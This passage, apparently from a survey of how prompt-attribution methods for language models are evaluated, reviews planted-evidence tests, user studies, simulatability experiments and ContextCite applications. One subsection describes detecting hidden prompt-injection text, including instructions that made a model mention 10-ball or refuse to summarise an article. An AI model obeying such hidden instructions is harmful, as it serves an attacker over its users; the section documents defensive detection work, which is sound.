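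An investigator who can change only the prompt can at least measure the probability of the reply with no context. If that probability is already high, low scores for the passages mean that the model can produce the reply without them, but are poor evidence about whether it used them.

### From controlled cases to ordinary prompts

Planted evidence is usually simpler than real evidence. A marker that determines the label is easier to find than ten weak hints that together support a conclusion, and LIME's precision dropped when the shortcut grew from one token to only two. Failure on a planted case is therefore more informative than success. A method that misses a decisive word may well fail on harder prompts too, but finding the word doesn't guarantee that the method can rank subtler evidence.

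The experiments with copies are closer to ordinary use, but they overstate how often the problem occurs because every prompt contained a copy by design. Of the 208 applicable questions from MMLongBench-Doc, 46 had an exact copy on another page. For about half of such questions, a standard keyword search returned both the marked page and a copy among its first five results. Together, these figures suggest that a five-page prompt would contain both copies for about one question in nine. In MMDocRAG, 24% of the candidate lists contained a marked and an unmarked source for the same fact.

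The benchmark DocAttriBench selects its correct locations by masking one element at a time and filters out ambiguous cases. It kept 68% of the single-page questions without a copy and 37% of those with one. The researchers did not have its filtering records, so they cannot be sure that filtering caused the difference. If it did, a method could score well partly because the benchmark leaves out many of the questions on which single deletions are least reliable.

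Fine-tuning is an imperfect substitute for ordinary training. The Aalto models were fine-tuned three times on a narrow set of texts, and may recall them differently from facts that appeared occasionally among trillions of words. Invented facts avoid part of this problem. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses them to test methods that trace answers to training documents. Because an invented fact did not exist before the experiment, only the documents that define it can be its source. The paper varies one property at a time, such as the number of documents that repeat the fact. Prompts could be tested in the same way, first with an invented fact stated once, then with copies of it, and finally after training the model on it.

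## Studies of users and of practical use

Ordinary prompts have no planted answer to check a ranking against, so some researchers instead ask whether rankings help the people or programs that use them. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this utility and distinguishes it from plausibility and faithfulness. A ranking can be useful for reasons unrelated to what drove the reply, so how much evidence usefulness gives of faithfulness depends on the task.

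### Which explanations people prefer

Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 people at a large technology company who described themselves as machine learning practitioners using language models. Respondents saw news articles and summaries by DistilBART (2020), with the article text coloured by attribution score. The survey contained seven pairwise comparisons: two between scalarizers, three between attribution methods and two between levels of detail.

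For the scalarizers, participants chose the version that better explained how the model had produced the summary, and then the version they preferred:

| Question | Attribution method | BERTScore | Log-probability | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the summary better | C-LIME | 54.5% | 35.2% | 10.2% |
| Explains the summary better | L-SHAP | 60.2% | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Preferred | C-LIME | 62.5% | 29.5% | 8.0% |
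| Preferred | L-SHAP | 64.8% | 31.8% | 3.4% |

Participants also favoured C-LIME over L-SHAP on both questions (p = 0.011 and p = 0.007, against a threshold of 0.017 after correcting for three comparisons). Neither method differed significantly from PartitionSHAP. A small majority (56%) preferred highlights that mixed sentences and phrases to highlights of whole sentences, but this could easily be chance.

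Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that the survey agrees with their automated tests overall, but the agreement is loose. In the deletion test on the same model and dataset, C-LIME and L-SHAP tied and PartitionSHAP was well behind, whereas the participants' choices put PartitionSHAP between the other two. The participants also favoured BERTScore, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues had recommended log-probability based on the deletion tests.

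Monteiro Paes and colleagues caution that their survey measured perceived fidelity, which may differ from actual fidelity. Someone who sees an article, a summary and some highlights can judge whether the highlighted text looks like a source for the summary, but cannot tell what the model would have written without that text. The result is therefore evidence of plausibility, and does not support their further suggestion that explaining a model from its text alone may sometimes involve no loss.

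People may also prefer explanations they can shape themselves. In *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), ten participants grouped the words of a prompt into units, and the paper's tool scored those units with KernelSHAP. Four experts compared the results with explanations from MExGen and PartitionSHAP. They chose the explanations with human-made units as the most helpful in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%.

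In one example, GPT-4o mini (2024) advised a customer who wanted well-done steak not to choose a restaurant that served only steak tartare. A user split the two top-ranked sentences into phrases such as "signature and only dish", and the explanation's score on a deletion-type test rose from 0.77 to 0.96. The user concluded that the model had reasoned correctly. *CafGa* displays this score to guard against confirmation bias, but using smaller units can by itself raise the score. The test counts the words removed, and a short decisive phrase has fewer words than the sentence around it, so removing only the phrase changes the answer sooner.

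The four novices in the study found the tool harder to use than the six participants with machine learning experience (3.0 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale), but rated it higher for helping them understand the model (6.3 against 5.8). With so few participants, the difference may be due to chance, and these ratings only measure how well participants felt they understood the model.

### Confidence and better decisions

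Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, showed rankings of prompt parts by Shapley value to 37 professionals who regularly program with language models. Participants found the rankings meaningful and reported more confidence in judging the model's output.

Whether that confidence is justified depends on how developers read the scores. Vitale and colleagues describe a coding prompt in which one requirement gets a score near zero. The model may have ignored the requirement, in which case the code could be wrong, or it may have been able to meet the requirement without being told. The score is low in both cases, so the developer has to inspect the code to find out which is true.

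Studies that measured decisions have been less encouraging. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reviews several from other uses of AI, including two from 2021. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people accept more incorrect recommendations without improving the human-AI team's performance. Jesus and colleagues found that people were less accurate with LIME or SHAP explanations than with the raw data alone. These studies did not test rankings of prompts, but they are a good reason not to treat reported confidence as evidence of better decisions.

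Highlights can save time whether or not they are faithful. In *HoT* (2025), language models marked the facts in the question that their answers referred to. People who checked the answers with these highlights took nearly 25% less time. The models wrote the highlights themselves, without perturbing any inputs, and a reader could save time just by skipping the unmarked text. *HoT* also relates its results to evidence that misleading citations cause people to trust wrong answers.

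### Checking an answer and answering again

A program can use a ranking to choose which text to give a model next. Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) tested two such uses of ContextCite with Llama-3-8B, on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches paired with Wikipedia articles. The model first answered each question from the full context. ContextCite then used 256 runs of the model to rank the context sentences by their importance to the answer.

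The first use was to have the model check its own answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave it only the top-ranked sentences, asked whether the answer followed from them, and used the probability of "yes" as a score. On both datasets, this score separated correct answers from incorrect ones substantially better than the score from checking against the full context.

In the second use, the model answered again using only the top-ranked sentences or, for HotpotQA, the whole of each short document that contained one. The number of top-ranked sentences ranged from 2 to 16 for HotpotQA, where contexts average 42 sentences, and from 8 to 128 for Natural Questions, where they average 103. On average, the new answers matched the correct ones more closely than the first answers did.

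ContextCite evidently kept useful information and discarded distractions. But the comparison was with the full context, and selecting text for relevance alone, without using the model, might have worked as well. In later work on AT2, their attention-based method, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that giving the model just the two passages relevant to each HotpotQA question also produced substantially better answers than the full context, although the choice of passages did not depend on the model's behaviour. Pruning with AT2 worked better than pruning with a surrogate fitted to 32 ablations, so the choice of ranking affects how well pruning works, but the more useful ranking is not necessarily more faithful. A stronger control would give the model the same number of sentences, chosen by their similarity to the question.

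A faithful ranking can make checking worse. Suppose the budget notes included the sentence "The budget meeting has moved to Thursday", but the model overlooked it and replied "Tuesday at three". Deleting that sentence would not change the reply, so its faithful score would be near zero. A checker that saw only the sentences that influenced the reply would confirm the mistake, whereas a search for sentences about the meeting would probably find the correction. Faithful scores are more helpful when the model has misread a sentence, because they lead the checker to it.

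### Finding text that steered a reply

The third use of ContextCite, finding text that an attacker has hidden in a document, comes closer to a test of faithfulness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether the hidden text ranked first, or at least among the top three sentences:

| Model and attack | Cases | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (2024), instructions written by hand | 20 | 90% | 100% |
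| Phi-3-mini, text optimised by computer | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, text optimised by computer | 91 | 98.9% | 100% |

They summarise this as success more than 95% of the time. That is roughly true of the three sets combined, but only because the Llama set is by far the largest.

For the optimised attacks, the evaluation included only cases in which the attack had worked, so the hidden text had probably influenced the reply. The rates do not measure false alarms. Some sentence always ranks first, even in a document nobody has tampered with, so a person still has to inspect whatever the method flags.

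Some of the misses may be correct rankings. One hidden instruction told Phi-3-mini to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, in a reply about a pool player. The model did so but took most of its reply from the genuine article, and the instruction ranked second or third. Another attack was meant to make the model refuse to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York. ContextCite ranked a genuine sentence about a protester who set himself on fire first. The model refused even without the hidden text, so ContextCite was probably right about the cause of the refusal, although it missed the attack.

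### Choosing which tokens to regenerate

If a ranking identifies the text that keeps a model's answer from changing, removing the top-ranked text should allow the answer to change. Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, tried this with diffusion language models, which fill in the masked positions of a reply over many steps in a flexible order. They gave the model new evidence after it had written part of its reasoning. A few steps later, they masked the answer again, along with some or all of the reasoning, and let the model fill in those positions again.

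To choose which reasoning tokens to mask, they used leave-one-out. With the answer masked, they removed each token in turn and measured the absolute change in the log-probability of the model's current decision. On 50 multiple-choice questions made from HotpotQA, with the models Dream 7B and LLaDA 8B (both 2025), the results with correct evidence were:

| What the model regenerated | Correct answers |
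|---|---|
| Answer only | 46% |
| Answer and the top-ranked tokens that held 80% of the total score | 65% |
| Answer and the top 75% of reasoning tokens | 70% |
| Answer and all of the reasoning | 99% |

Masking the top-ranked half of the tokens gave 16.8 points higher accuracy than masking random sets of the same size, and the advantage was 18.2 points for the tokens that held 80% of the score. But no ranking provided what Liao and Li called a compact repair, a partial reset within five points of the full one. This is probably because the reasoning is redundant, so what remains may be enough to restore the old answer.

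The direction of the score also matters. Liao and Li built a second ranking from how much masking the answer changed the probability of each reasoning token. The tokens selected by this ranking were no better than a random selection, although it looked precise because a quarter of the tokens held 97.3% of the total score. Its correlation with the first ranking was only 0.115.

The random sets were the same size, so the experiment is good evidence that the leave-one-out scores reflect influence on the decision. Resetting the top-ranked tokens is less promising as a way to correct a model, because when the new evidence was false, it raised the share of replies that followed that evidence from 30% to about 75%. The ranking found tokens that kept the model to its earlier decision, whether that decision was right or wrong.

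*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) similarly suggests using importance rankings to find which parts of a prompt to rewrite. Masking about two top-ranked input tokens on average was enough to stop a model from producing the token that began an error. This shows that the masked tokens influenced the error, but the model may still produce a different wrong token.

### Predicting the model's answers

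A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do. Researchers call this simulatability, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats it as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person or a language model. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which people predict the model's output first without an explanation and then with one. The gain in accuracy measures how much the explanation helped.

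Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, applied the procedure to MExGen's rankings, with GPT-5-mini (2025) as the predictor. They took 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini saw a model's answer to the first question and had to predict its answer to the second. The table gives the change in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, when it also saw an explanation of the first answer:

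| Explanation | Llama 3 8B (2024) | Mistral 7B (2023) | Qwen2.5 7B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top-ranked sentence and its top word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top-ranked word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Ranked text, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's justification after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

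A random sentence from the passage raised accuracy for Llama by only 4.5 points, so the ranking selected something useful. Hong and Roth say the difference comes from meaningful attribution. But the prompt they gave GPT-5-mini left out the passage, so a quoted sentence also gave the predictor facts it lacked. Many questions in the dataset closely resemble others about the same passage, so the sentence behind the first answer may well help with the second question whichever model is answering. A sentence chosen for its similarity to the first question might have helped as much.

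Other results in the study fit this explanation. Rewriting the ranked text more fluently, but in fewer words, removed most of the gain. One model's step-by-step reasoning also helped predict the other models' answers almost as well as their own reasoning did. Qwen's reasoning, for example, improved predictions of Llama's answers by 22.8 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own. Most of that benefit must have come from information about the passage and the task. Hong and Roth did not try swapping MExGen's rankings between models, although doing so would show how much of the 16.9 points was specific to Llama.

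The gain also depended on the predictor. With DeepSeek-R1 (2025) in place of GPT-5-mini, the top-ranked sentence improved predictions for Llama by only 3.9 points. With GPT-5-mini, adding the top word to the same sentence halved the gain for Llama, which is odd because the predictor then had strictly more information. Evidently, both the wording and the content of an explanation affect the result.

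Hong and Roth also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B, to imitate each of the three models, with or without the explanations as extra training material. This student could see the passage when it answered new questions. Adding the top-ranked sentences to its training data changed its accuracy by −1.0 points for Llama, 0.0 for Mistral and +0.2 for Qwen. This null result would be expected if the sentences had helped GPT-5-mini mainly by quoting the passage, but the student may instead have failed to learn from them.

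A more direct test would give the predictor the whole prompt and ask for the effect of changes to it, such as deleting both copies of a fact. Comparing predictions made with the true ranking, a random ranking and a ranking from a different model would then show whether the predictor had learned anything specific to this model from the true ranking.
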